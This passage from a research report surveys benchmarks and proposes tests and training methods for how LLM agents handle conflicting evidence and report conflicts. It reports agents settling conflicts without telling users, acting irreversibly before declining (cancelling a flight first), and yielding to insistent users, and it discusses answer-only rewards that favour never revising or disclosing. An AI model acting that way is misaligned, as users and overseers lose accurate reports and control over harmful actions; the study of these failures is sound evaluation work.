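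In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, the agent mentioned the conflict in 5.1% of runs and stopped to ask in 5.9%. In 876 of the 887 runs where it settled the conflict by calling a tool, it wrote no accompanying text. The few good responses were short. In one, the stored procedure required an error summary in JSON, but the user preferred plain language. The agent produced the JSON, noted the preference and added a plain-language explanation.

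Lee and colleagues give the clearest evidence that models sometimes notice a conflict and don't report it. When asked directly, models acknowledged the conflict between two instructions 72% of the time. Of their ordinary answers, 22% acknowledged it, 36% mentioned some tension without saying that the instructions were incompatible, and 42% mentioned nothing. However, models may be more likely to smooth over conflicting instructions than conflicting facts.

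### What happens when the prompt asks for disclosure

Telling an agent to disclose conflicts barely reduced how often it adopted wrong results in Yang's tests, but the instruction can change what the user learns. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of a model and an agent program, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenHands with GPT-5. The researchers chose multi-step research questions on which the model had a confident but wrong belief. Their escalation rate is the share of wrong final answers in which the agent acknowledged any remaining uncertainty.

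They then added a short clause to the system prompt, telling the agent to consider other readings of the evidence, name unresolved conflicts and rate its own handling of them. On a benchmark called MoNaCo, escalation rose sharply:

| Agent | Escalation rate before | Escalation rate after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% |
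| Qwen-Agent with Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%, or roughly seven fewer right answers per 100 questions. But wrong answers given without any warning would fall from about 69 to about 30. By the rule above, the trade is worthwhile if an unflagged error does much more harm than a flagged one, which is likely in medical research and less likely in a pub quiz.

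That calculation leaves out warnings on correct answers, because the escalation rate covers only wrong ones. An agent that hedged every answer would score 100%. The study shows that these agents can express uncertainty when told to, but not that they do so mainly when they are wrong. Sun and colleagues also did not test whether the difference between the prompted and unprompted runs was statistically significant.

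Without the prompt, the more accurate agents tended to flag fewer of their errors. The escalation rate fell from about 38% where accuracy was low to under 10% where it was high. One possible reason is that benchmarks and training usually reward a confident guess if it is correct but never reward admitting uncertainty. But the comparison covers different models, programs and sets of questions, so it can't show that greater accuracy causes agents to flag fewer errors.

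The agents usually came across the conflicting answers early, and their mentions of them were concentrated in the first tenth of a run. By the time an agent writes its final answer, an early doubt may be hundreds of lines back. Sun and colleagues recommend giving agents an explicit action for abstaining or referring a conflict to the user, so that the final answer can reflect that doubt.

### Refusing to act on conflicting records

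In *AgentAbstain*, Liu and colleagues tested whether agents speak up in time, which a disclosure rate doesn't show. They used 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks in simulated workplaces and services, with one task in each pair containing a reason not to go ahead. In the 30 pairs on conflicting evidence, a tool result contradicts either the user or another tool result. For example, the user says a meeting is at 2 p.m., but the calendar lists it at 3 p.m.

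If a task changes something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, a program checks whether the agent made the change, and a language model judges whether the agent's final message went ahead or declined. Both results must match the right response for that task. If the task only calls for information, only the language model's judgment counts. Declining can mean refusing or asking for clarification, but an agent that stops responding halfway through gets no credit. The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent handled both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

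Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories, with an average paired accuracy of 28% across 17 models. The scores for seven of them were:

| Model | Paired accuracy on conflicting evidence | Average over all eight categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 59.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.7% | 53.4% |
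| Kimi K2.5 | 16.7% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.4% | 40.6% |

Small differences between models mean little here, because with only 30 pairs, one pair changes a model's score by more than three points, and each model ran each task only once. The overall weakness is clearer, since agents passed the ordinary tasks in this category 43 percentage points more often than the tasks where they should have declined.

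In three categories, the reason to decline appears only during the run. In 74% of the failed runs in these categories, the agent had already received that reason in a tool result and went ahead anyway.

Models refused at nearly the same rate whether the task would change something (63% of responses, as classified by the judge) or only called for information (62%). Under the rule above, an agent should be more cautious when an error would be harder to undo. Some of the changes may have been easy to reverse, but the similar rates still suggest that models don't adjust much for the consequences of an error.

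Across all eight categories, agents declined properly in 59.9% of the runs where they should have. In 17.8% they made no change but didn't clearly decline, and in 19.7% they went ahead without objecting. In the remaining 2.6%, they usually acted first and then told the user that they had declined or could not proceed. Seven models, for instance, left a customer without a seat by cancelling the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

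The scoring is too strict for reversible work. An agent that makes a change fails the task, however clearly it reports the conflict. That rule is right for cancelling a flight but harder to defend for a draft document that the user can edit, where finishing the draft and flagging the disputed figure may cause the least trouble. A low score shows that an agent rarely declines to act when sources conflict, but a user might find some of those failures acceptable.

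### When the user is one of the sources

Asking the user works less well when the user is the one who is wrong. The 238 tasks in *KC-Bench* test this in conversations with a simulated user. Lyu and colleagues divided them into three types:

- In 71 factual tasks, the user's request rests on a false belief. One user wants the import tariff on sushi and says that sushi comes from Korea. The agent's instructions tell it to correct false premises before using a tool.
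- In 93 retail tasks, the customer's details don't match the account. The agent has to clarify this before it reveals or changes anything.
- In 74 personal-assistant tasks, the records include an expired entry and a current one, and the user asks for the expired one.

An agent passes if it explicitly identifies the conflict and doesn't expose or change protected data. These are the scores after people had checked the runs:

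| Model | Factual | Retail | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.6% | 38.0% | 67.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53.5% | 62.0% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.7% | 19.4% | 37.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.1% | 73.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.9% | 50.5% | 62.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 38.0% | 46.2% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18.3% | 65.2% | 69.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.5% | 11.8% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% | 50.5% | 79.7% |

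No model did well on all three types, and a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the others. Gemini 3 Flash had the best score on the personal-assistant tasks and the worst on the factual ones. A developer who tests an agent only on outdated records could easily miss that it accepts false claims from users.

Every task contains a conflict, so unlike *AgentAbstain*, the benchmark doesn't penalize false alarms. An agent that questioned every customer's identity would do well on the retail tasks, even though it would annoy most real customers.

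In the factual tasks, agents often seemed to have the right answer but began to reason correctly only after the user sounded less sure of the wrong one. In a personal-assistant task, the records held a working phone number and an old one marked "Not in Use". Some models at first identified the old number as expired, but when the user kept insisting on it, models including GPT-5.1 passed it to the tool. Lyu and colleagues give an example of this reversal but no rate, so it may be common or rare.

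The example shows that telling the user about a conflict isn't always enough. The agent had the evidence and initially reached the right conclusion, but abandoned both when the user insisted. A user who wants to call an expired number can reasonably overrule the agent after hearing that it is out of use, but a customer whose name doesn't match the account can't settle the conflict just by insisting. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend that ordinary software, not the model, enforce identity and permission checks. Where such a check exists, it matters less whether the agent speaks up, because the software blocks the action anyway.

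### Between the evidence and the act

An agent can also ask or stop too early, before it has looked at evidence it could have checked. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 656 test cases that cover both mistakes. In one, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. Before issuing it, the agent has to find the right charge, confirm that it is a duplicate and check that it qualifies. A program checks the record of tool calls to see whether the agent established each fact about that charge before it acted. Looking up a different charge for the same amount doesn't count, even if the refund turns out to be correct.

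The researchers tested five models, each in two agent programs. In the 175 cases where the right outcome was no action, agents stopped before finishing the necessary investigation in 22% to 63% of runs, depending on the combination of model and program. In the 131 cases that called for a single action, agents that acted did so before they had all the required evidence 37% to 67% of the time. When agents acted with all the evidence, nine of the ten combinations carried out the action correctly at least 93% of the time.

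The agents' weakness is therefore in gathering enough evidence before they act. Lin and colleagues also gave three of the combinations the same single-action cases as written decisions, asking them to allow, block or defer a proposed action. The combinations were right at least 95% of the time on these, but succeeded at most 52% of the time when they had to gather the evidence themselves. The agents could not see the list of facts that the scoring program required, so some of the "early" actions may reflect a different view of what needed checking.

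In a further test on 43 cases, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable. Three agents acted less often, but still went ahead in 47% to 54% of runs. In nearly all of those runs, the agent called the tool that should have returned the record. A warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect.

The agents became more cautious when the person making the request said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The number of runs in which the agent acted fell from 23 to 6 each for DeepSeek and Qwen, and from 20 to 10 for GLM. This seems to contradict *KC-Bench*, where agents gave in to a user's claims. The claim may have drawn attention to the gap. An agent that might have overlooked an empty result now had a statement it couldn't confirm and that resembled an attempt to skip a check. In *KC-Bench*, the pressure came from repeated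 insistence over several turns. Neither study tested this explanation.

Agents may handle a visible contradiction better than a missing record. If so, a tool could help by stating the gap explicitly. For example, it could return "no eligibility record found, refund not confirmed" instead of an empty list, which an agent can easily overlook.

These results suggest that an agent deciding whether to ask or stop should first run any easy check that could settle the conflict, then apply the reporting rule to what remains. An agent that asks before checking takes up the user's attention with something it could have found out itself, and even an honest report may come too late if the agent acts before checking.

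### Two final reports

In the slow-website case, suppose the agent has checked the connections, found that the site often uses all of them, and raised the limit. A poor final report might read:

> I found a database issue that was slowing the website and have optimised the configuration. Some of the monitoring data was inconclusive, so I suggest monitoring performance.

The second sentence looks like disclosure but omits which data conflicted, what the agent changed and what to watch for. If the timeouts return, the user will have to start the investigation again.

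A good report is longer and more specific:

> The website is slow, most likely because it opens too few database connections and requests have to queue. The log tool shows 140 timeouts on database calls between 2 and 3 p.m., but the metrics tool shows the database at only 30% load in that hour. A shortage of connections would explain both results, and the site was using all 20 of its connections during 132 of the timeouts. I have raised the connection limit to 40 but have not moved the database to a larger server. The load figure is an hourly average, so it could hide short spikes. If the timeouts continue tomorrow, or minute-by-minute figures show load above 80%, I was probably wrong and the larger server is worth trying. My change can be undone by setting the limit back to 20.

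This report names both tools and what each one showed, then gives the agent's choice, the reason for it and the evidence that would change it. The likely cause comes first, so a user in a hurry can stop after one sentence. A user who knows that the metrics tool reads the backup machine can see that the 30% figure doesn't describe the main database, and can tell the agent before it relies on that figure again.

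## Measuring whether an agent favours the view it already held

A clear final report lets a user correct one run, but a developer also needs to know whether the agent tends to settle contradictions in favour of its earlier conclusion. A single run rarely shows this, so the developer has to compare many runs that differ only in that earlier conclusion.

### What the usual scores miss

Accuracy mixes the quality of an agent's first guess with its willingness to revise. An agent whose first conclusions are right 80% of the time and who never revises them scores 80%. An agent that starts out right 60% of the time and corrects half of its errors also scores 80%.

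Adoption and override rates make an agent that never changes its mind appear to have good judgement, because its override rate is low. The same agent would also score 100% on retention, because it would keep all its correct answers. None of these scores shows what the agent would have done if it had started from the opposite view.

Two faults can also cancel each other out. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), who studied how advice changes a model's answers in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, also measured confidence. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice of a stated accuracy with its first answer either visible or hidden. They compared its final confidence in that answer with the confidence that Bayes' rule would give, on a scale from 0 to 1:

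| What the model saw | Final confidence compared with Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| Its own answer, no advice | 0.21 too high |
| Opposing advice, own answer hidden | 0.30 too low |
| Opposing advice and its own answer | 0.09 too high |

When the model could not see its own answer, its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as the opposing advice justified. Seeing its answer pushed its confidence the other way, so a tester who looked only at the last row would think the model handled opposing advice fairly well.

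*Belief Engine* (2026) makes a similar point with simulated debaters. One setting in its model controls how strongly a debater holds its initial opinion, and another controls how much each new piece of evidence counts. Different combinations of these settings can produce quite different intermediate opinions but the same final opinion.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) comes closer to measuring the tendency directly. It uses generated conversations about invented things with names like "Kitylu". Each conversation states general rules and then adds one fact at a time. Some facts support the hypothesis in question and others defeat it. The paper's BiasGap score is a model's accuracy after a supporting fact minus its accuracy after a defeating one, counting only turns where the model has just answered that the hypothesis holds. Nearly all of the nine models tested had a positive gap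 on one of the test's two main kinds of reasoning. Several identified a fact as weakening the hypothesis but still didn't change their answer.

BiasGap would detect an agent that never revises its answer. But the supporting and defeating facts differ, and a rule with an exception may be harder to follow than a rule without one. The model also produces its own starting answer, so the questions it first answers "yes" may differ from the rest. A tester can avoid both problems by keeping the evidence the same and changing the starting answer.

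### Assigning the earlier conclusion at random

Take the slow website, with two possible causes: an overloaded database (A) and inefficient page code (B). A coin toss decides which of them the agent's earlier note blames. The agent then receives the same load figures and the same logs in either case, and gives its final answer. Over many such items, the tester computes:

D = P(final answer is A, after earlier conclusion A) − P(final answer is A, after earlier conclusion B)

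The parts of this test come from existing designs, such as the hidden and visible answers that Kumaran and colleagues used. The index D and its combination with the other measures below are this report's proposals, not established benchmarks. The numbers in the worked examples are invented.

Suppose a tester runs 200 items in each condition. Agents that start from A finish with A in 140 runs, or 70%. Agents that start from B finish with A in 80 runs, or 40%. D is therefore 0.30. If the two conditions are independent, its standard error is

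√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.047

which gives a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.39. The evidence was the same in both conditions, so the coin toss alone shifted the final answer by 30 percentage points.

Using the same 200 items in both conditions usually makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that on 70 items the agent finishes with A only when it started from A, and on 10 items only when it started from B. D is still (70 − 10)/200 = 0.30, but the standard error falls to about 0.039. Xiao and Yu paired their search tests this way, with about 200 invented worlds per comparison.

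An agent may prefer A for a reason unrelated to its earlier conclusion, perhaps because databases cause many slow websites. This preference raises both percentages, so subtracting one from the other mostly removes it. It is a problem only when it is so strong that the agent nearly always answers A, because the earlier conclusion can then make little difference. The tester should therefore also run each item with no earlier conclusion. If the agent answers A 55% of the time in those runs, the two earlier conclusions in the example above shift its answers by about the same amount in opposite directions.

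*Martingale Score* (2025) offers an alternative that doesn't need staged conclusions. A rational agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move, because if it could, it would already have moved them. So if agents that start out 70% confident finish at 78% on average, and those that start at 30% finish at 22%, they aren't updating rationally. The score is the slope of the change in belief against the starting belief, here 16/40, or 0.4. A positive slope indicates entrenchment, and a negative slope indicates overreaction.

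This method works on ordinary runs without an answer key, but it requires a numerical belief, which a model judge has to estimate from the agent's text. It can also make an underconfident agent look entrenched, a problem that random assignment avoids. If an agent states 70% confidence in views that are right 90% of the time, fair evidence will raise its confidence on average, so the slope will be positive even though the agent doesn't favour the view it already held.

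The result may not be positive. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the same slope to models searching for the best candidate in a large set of combinations, and the results ruled out entrenchment. The models seemed to overwrite most of their prior belief at the first step.

### How much depends on authorship

An agent might follow an earlier conclusion because it is the agent's own, or because any stated view influences it. To separate these effects, the tester repeats the experiment but attributes the same conclusion to someone else. Suppose agents now finish with A in 55% of runs after an earlier A and in 45% after an earlier B. D is then 0.10, which is the effect of reading anyone's conclusion. The remaining 0.20 of the original 0.30 is the effect of the conclusion being the agent's own.

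That remainder is less certain than either value of D, because it combines the errors of four percentages. Its standard error is about 0.07, and its 95% interval is roughly 0.07 to 0.33. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 380 items per condition.

Existing results conflict on how much of an agent's preference for its earlier view comes from having written it. The model that Kumaran and colleagues tested changed its answer less often when it could see that answer. This gap vanished when they attributed the answer to a different model: the tested model departed from it in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. That suggests authorship explains nearly all of the preference. Xiao and Yu, however, found no detectable effect when they described a record of searches as another assistant's work. The results may differ because the first study used a one-letter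 answer and the second used a list of ten searches.

The label is also only one possible signal of authorship. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that review their own work, found that stating who wrote something made little difference to a model's ratings. Placing it in the model's own earlier turn made the ratings more favourable, especially if the model had written it. The IBIS test by Zhang and colleagues also moved the material rather than only relabelling it.

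A tester should therefore present the same conclusion in three ways: in the agent's own turn, in a user message that calls it the agent's notes, and in a user message that calls it another assistant's notes. If D is 0.30, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively, position accounts for 0.16 of the effect and the label for only 0.04. In that case, a developer would gain more from moving old conclusions out of the agent's turns than from rewording them.

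### Extra checks and selective disclosure

An agent can favour its earlier conclusion without misreading any evidence, by double-checking only the results that contradict it. Random assignment makes this easy to measure, because the same result supports the agent's earlier conclusion in half of the runs and contradicts it in the other half. Suppose the metrics tool reports normal database load, and agents that had blamed the database run another check in 60% of cases, while agents that had blamed the page code do so in 20%. The checking gap is the difference between these rates, 40 percentage points.

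The gap in rechecking can produce a large D on its own. Suppose a noisy tool returns A or B with equal probability, and an agent always accepts the last reading. If the agent stops when the first reading matches its earlier view but repeats the call once when it doesn't, it will finish with A in 75% of runs where it earlier held A and in 25% where it earlier held B. D is the difference between these rates, 0.50, even though the agent never rejected a final reading.

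Checking surprising results more often is sensible when the earlier conclusion has real support. If an agent has good reason to think A is 80% likely, and its tool is right 90% of the time, the tool has a 31% chance of being wrong when it returns B but only a 3% chance when it returns A. In the proposed test, a coin flip chose the earlier conclusion and the early evidence favours neither answer, so the agent doesn't have this reason to check surprising results more often.

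To measure checking, the tester has to let the agent choose its own tool calls, so agents with different conclusions may collect different evidence. The tester can script the tools so that the same sequence of calls always gets the same responses. The tester can also run a version that gives the agent all the evidence at once and allows no further calls. If D is large only when the agent can choose its calls, the problem is in how it searches or when it stops.

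The other companion measure compares how often the agent tells the user about the conflict when it keeps its earlier view and when it changes its mind. In the worked example, the agent keeps its earlier view in 260 of the 400 runs (140 that start and end with A, and 120 that start and end with B) and changes its mind in the other 140. Suppose it mentions the conflicting evidence in 26 of the 260 runs and 56 of the 140. Its overall disclosure rate is about 20%, but it discloses 40% of the time when it changes its mind and only 10% when it doesn't, so users would rarely learn about evidence the agent resisted.

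This comparison is weaker than D because the coin doesn't decide which view wins. An earlier view usually loses when the opposing evidence is strong, and strong evidence gives the agent more to report. The tester can reduce this problem by looking only at items where both runs ended with the same answer. On those items, the earlier view won in one run and lost in the other, with the same evidence available. In the example, that leaves about 92 of the 200 items if the two runs on an item are independent, and more if they tend to agree.

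### Scores that belong beside D

An agent can have a D of zero if it abandons its conclusion at every new result or answers at random, because in both cases its final answer doesn't depend on where it started. Evaluations should therefore report at least two other scores alongside D.

One measure is accuracy on the same items. The other is the rate of needless reversals, which requires a separate set of control items. In each control item, the context contains strong evidence for the right answer, the agent has already reached that answer, and the next result is irrelevant or much weaker than the earlier evidence. *DERELAB* contains examples that could serve as models for these items, including facts about an unrelated property or a different branch of a category hierarchy.

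The table assumes that each item has two possible answers and that, in the main items, the later evidence always points to the right one. In the control items, the last result seems to point weakly to the wrong answer.

| What the agent does | D | Accuracy on the main items | Needless reversals on the control items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs all the evidence correctly | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Never changes its conclusion | 1 | 50% | 0% |
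| Adopts whatever the last result suggests | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Answers at random | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Always abandons its earlier conclusion | −1 | 50% | 100% |

Only the control items distinguish an agent that weighs evidence from one that follows the latest result. Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma could not see its own earlier answer, it abandoned that answer in 85.0% of cases after opposing advice, including advice whose stated accuracy was no better than chance. A developer who lowered D by hiding earlier conclusions from such a model could easily make needless reversals more common.

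The tester should also record undecided answers separately, because an agent that never chooses an answer will have a D of zero. In Xiao and Yu's test of result order, GLM-5 had the smallest effect, 7.6 percentage points, but it declined to choose an answer in 89% of runs. Leaving out the undecided runs could bias the result, because the earlier conclusion may affect which runs end undecided. The tester should instead count them as "not A" in the main calculation, repeat the calculation with B in place of A, and report how often undecided runs occur in each condition.

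### What can distort the result

**The agent may have reason to trust its earlier conclusion.** It doesn't know that a coin flip chose that conclusion. If it reads "the database is the bottleneck" and can't see why it wrote that, it can reasonably give the sentence some weight, since its conclusions are presumably right more often than chance. The test should therefore keep the observations behind the conclusion in the context, and they should support A and B equally. Repeating the test without those observations would show how much more the agent relies on its conclusion after compaction, when some extra reliance is reasonable.

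**Text that a tester inserts into the agent's turn may differ from what the agent would write** in style, confidence or quality of reasoning. The finding by Khullar and colleagues suggests that using such text can understate how much the agent favours the view it already held. A model's safety layer may also block the inserted text, as Claude Fable 5's did with the fabricated tool histories in Xiao and Yu's study.

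They also tried rigging agents' first five searches to lead them to a dead end, so that the agents did the unproductive work themselves. But many runs ended before the agent reached an unrigged search. Only 12.5% of Qwen3-Next's runs got that far, compared with 99.5% of Claude Opus 5's, so the runs that did were a very uneven sample.

A better option is to sample the agent repeatedly on balanced early evidence until it has written at least one conclusion for A and one for B. The coin flip then determines which of the two the run continues from. This excludes items on which the agent always reaches the same conclusion, so the result applies only to items on which it can reach either.

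**D depends on the strength of the evidence.** Suppose an agent always picks the likelier answer but counts its own earlier conclusion as 4-to-1 evidence. That conclusion determines the answer on every item where the later evidence favours either answer by less than 4 to 1, and on no others. If 30% of the items fall within that range, D is 0.30. The same agent would have a D of 1 if every item fell within the range, and 0 if none did. Testers should therefore compare agents on the same items and report D separately for weak, moderate and strong evidence.

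**The order of the later results matters.** Xiao and Yu measured order effects of up to 66 percentage points in search, which is large enough to hide a D of 0.30. Each order should therefore appear equally often with each earlier conclusion. Details of the program that runs the agent can matter as much. In an early version of their test, an agent could exceed its limit of three calls by making several in one turn, and the order effect for Opus 5 was 7 points. When the program counted every call, the effect was 36 points. In the final version, which also kept the documents on the first page identical, the effect was 26 points.

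**Small changes of wording can reverse a ranking**, as the changes in retention between the three wordings of *MemToC* show. The wording also changed the share of wrong tool results that a model repeated when its memory was also wrong, by 11 to 18 points. The instructions that Varlamov and colleagues added as remedies raised average retention in 11 of 12 pairs of model and instruction, but only three of those gains held under every wording.

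One sentence in the prompt ruled out another tool call and gave no information about which source to trust. Removing it barely changed Llama 8B's retention, but the model followed correct tool results 9.3 points less often. On part of an earlier version of the benchmark, removing the sentence had appeared to lower retention from 75% to 47%, but that drop did not reappear.

The choice of wrong answers also had a large effect. When the researchers replaced nearly all of the wrong values in an early version with more carefully chosen ones, all five models repeated wrong values 15 to 22 points more often. Over the benchmark's revisions, measured retention for the 70B model fell from 83.7% to 21.3%. A tester should use at least three wordings and treat a difference between agents as established only if it appears with every wording.

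**The agent may recognise the test.** Invented names stop a model from answering from memory, but they also make a task look artificial, and a model that identifies a task as a test may weigh evidence more carefully than usual. None of the studies described here measures how much this would change D. Testers can partly check for it by building some items from real trajectories and comparing D between those and the invented ones. They can also ask the same model whether each trajectory looks like a test, then compare D between the items it labels as tests and the rest. They should ask in a separate conversation, because asking during the run would reveal the test.

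**Missing answers can hide the effect.** Fable 5's empty responses left only 135 of 200 pairs usable in the test of result order. The measured effect was 9.6 points, but it could have been anywhere from −8.5 to 28.5, depending on the missing answers.

### Grading the answers

D requires only a label for each final answer: A, B or undecided. Current models are good at assigning these labels. On 330 test answers with known labels, all seven of Xiao and Yu's model judges scored at least 96.7%, while a rule-based program scored 63.3%, partly because it couldn't label an answer as undecided.

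Grading errors still occur. Some of Xiao and Yu's judges had read only the first 2,000 characters of long answers, and regrading 342 of these in full changed 35 labels. Varlamov and colleagues found a much larger effect when they rescored a pilot run of Llama. When they extracted the stated answer, they counted the model as following the wrong tool result 47% of the time. With a cruder method, which measured word overlap, the figure was 6%, because long answers contain many words besides the answer itself.

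Disclosure is much harder to grade. People identified 11 acknowledgements in 118 answers from an earlier version of *MemToC*. A pattern matcher, which looks for typical phrases, found only 2 of them. A model judge found 8 (a recall of 0.73), but it also wrongly flagged about 13 other answers (a precision of 0.38). The true disclosure rate was 9%, but the pattern matcher would have put it at about 2% or a little more, depending on its false alarms, and the judge at 18%.

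Errors like these can create an apparent disclosure gap where none exists. Varlamov and colleagues suspect that their judge raised more false alarms on longer answers, and an agent that has changed its mind may well write more. Suppose an agent discloses 9% of conflicts whether it keeps or drops its earlier view. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of the non-disclosing answers when the agent keeps its view and 20% when it drops it, the measured disclosure rates will be 11% and 25%. The same errors would do more harm if a developer used the judge's verdicts as a reward in training.

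A tester can correct an automatic count with human labels:

true rate = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × share of unflagged answers that are real disclosures

For the judge above, this gives 0.178 × 0.38 + 0.822 × 0.031, or about 9%. The correction's accuracy depends on the sample behind it. Precision falls when real disclosures become rarer, so figures from one agent or one version of a test may not apply to another. On the current version of *MemToC*, people found no acknowledgements in 120 answers, so any flag on those answers would have been false.

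Human labels also depend on the definition of an acknowledgement. The first instructions for *MemToC* left open whether a remark that the tool's output didn't match the question counted as one. The revised instructions required the answer to refer to the model's own knowledge, and 44 of 77 answers that both annotators had counted as acknowledgements no longer qualified. For the test proposed here, a suitable definition is a message to the user that identifies the evidence against the final answer, so "Some of the data was inconclusive" would not count.

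### A minimum protocol

A developer could run a basic version of the test as follows:

1. **Write the items.** Prepare 200 main items with two plausible answers, balanced early evidence, and later evidence of varying strength that supports A in half of the items and B in the other half. Add 100 control items for needless reversals.
2. **Collect the conclusions.** Sample the agent on the early evidence of each main item until it has written a conclusion for A and one for B. Replace any item on which it writes only one of them.
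3. **Run five conditions.** Continue each main item from the agent's own A, from its own B, from each of the same two conclusions attributed to someone else, and from no conclusion. Vary the order of the later results evenly across conditions.
4. **Repeat with three wordings.** This takes 3,000 main runs and 300 control runs. The three runs of an item under different wordings are not independent, so compute the uncertainty by resampling whole items.
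5. **Have people label a sample.** Two people who don't know the condition label the final answer and any disclosure in 200 messages, half from runs where the earlier view won and half from runs where it lost. Check the automatic grader against them separately for each half.
6. **Report the scores together.** Give D and its interval for each wording, the part due to authorship, accuracy, needless reversals, the checking gap, the disclosure gap, and the shares of undecided and missing answers.

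The developer should write down the definitions and the main comparison before the first run, because with so many conditions and scores, some difference will look important by chance.

The human sample is large enough to detect a disclosure gap of 30 percentage points, such as 10% against 40%, but not a gap of 5. If people find only a few disclosures, the developer should report the count with its interval and leave out the automatic grader's results, because so few examples can't show how many disclosures the grader misses.

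## Training an agent to follow the evidence and report conflicts

If an agent sticks to its earlier conclusions despite contrary evidence, a developer can change its prompt, label its tool results or hide part of its history without changing the model itself. Training could in principle remove the fault, but attempts so far have brought modest gains, and several made agents worse at something else.

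### Three training methods

In the earlier slow website example, the agent has written that the database is the bottleneck, and the metrics tool has just returned a normal load.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good examples. An example here would contain the transcript up to the load reading, followed by a good continuation in which the agent looks at lock waits and then tells the user which results conflicted. Training makes the model more likely to produce each word of that continuation. The continuation often comes from a different model. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, points out that the agent then never learns from the situations its own actions lead to.

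Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two continuations of the same text. The preferred one might check lock waits, and the rejected one might read "Averages hide short spikes, so the database is still the cause." If π is the model in training and π₀ is the original, DPO increases the margin

m = log [π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

The margin grows if the preferred text becomes more likely or the rejected text becomes less likely. An agent can therefore learn to stop repeating a tool's answer without learning to give the right one.

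In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts one task several times, and a program or another model gives each attempt a reward. The method then compares the rewards within the group, as *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026), a paper on medical agents, describes. In the simplest version, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If four attempts get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. If all four get the same reward, the agent learns nothing from that task.

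### How ordinary training could produce the fault

*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) sets out the usual objective for training agents, which is to maximise the expected value of a reward R(y), where y is the whole trajectory. But R depends only on whether the final answer matches the known one.

If the database really was at fault, a score based on final answers gives an agent as much credit for dismissing the load reading as for investigating it. Investigating can even lower the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent never revises its first conclusion and is right in 80% of training tasks, so it scores 80%. Another agent checks every contradictory result. It runs out of steps in 15% of tasks and is right in 90% of the rest, so it scores 76.5% (0.90 × 0.85). Training would therefore favour the agent that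 never revises. Neither agent gets any credit for telling the user about the conflict.

Imitating successful runs has similar problems. A filter that keeps runs with correct answers also keeps those that got there by luck. Zhang and Shou (2026) point out in *ReGRPO* that successful runs contain few recoveries from failure, and that a final reward of zero doesn't show which step went wrong. If the tools in training are nearly always right, the agent has little reason to learn when to doubt them.

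This explanation is still conjecture. To test it, a developer would have to train two models, one with a reward for checking and reporting and one without, and compare how often each resolves conflicts without reporting them. Some evidence fits it. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 runs of Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had all passed an automatic check of the final answer. In 12.5% of them, the assistant had met conflicting sources and not acknowledged the conflict. Those runs would have earned full reward if the reward were based on that check. Claude Opus 4.6's memorised "48" also shows that rewarding the final answer can teach a model to override its own correct calculation, although in that case the answer key was wrong.

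### Fine-tuning on balanced conflicts

Varlamov and colleagues fine-tuned the four instruction-trained models in *MemToC* with SFT and DPO. They made two training examples from each question, one with a correct tool result and one with a wrong one. On the MASH question, the preferred answer was Harry Morgan in both. The rejected answer in DPO was McLean Stevenson, whether or not the tool had returned it. A model that always copied the tool, or always contradicted it, would be right in only half of the examples.

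The researchers divided the questions into two sets, keeping related questions together, then trained on one set and tested on the other, and swapped them. In an earlier split, some questions had been in both training and testing, and DPO had appeared to raise Llama's retention by 24 percentage points. After the researchers removed the overlap and retrained the models, the gain was 5.8 points.

Training, like the prompts, passed the test if it raised retention with no detected fall in the use of correct tool results. Two of the four models passed, each with both methods. The table shows changes in percentage points.

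| Model | Method | Kept a correct answer | Followed a correct tool | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | +14.3 | No clear change | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | +5.8 | No fall detected | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | SFT | +17.0 | +5.6 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | DPO | +9.3 | No fall detected | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SFT | No improvement | +5.9 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | No clear change | No clear change | No |
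| Mistral 7B | SFT | +41.8 | −27.6 | No |
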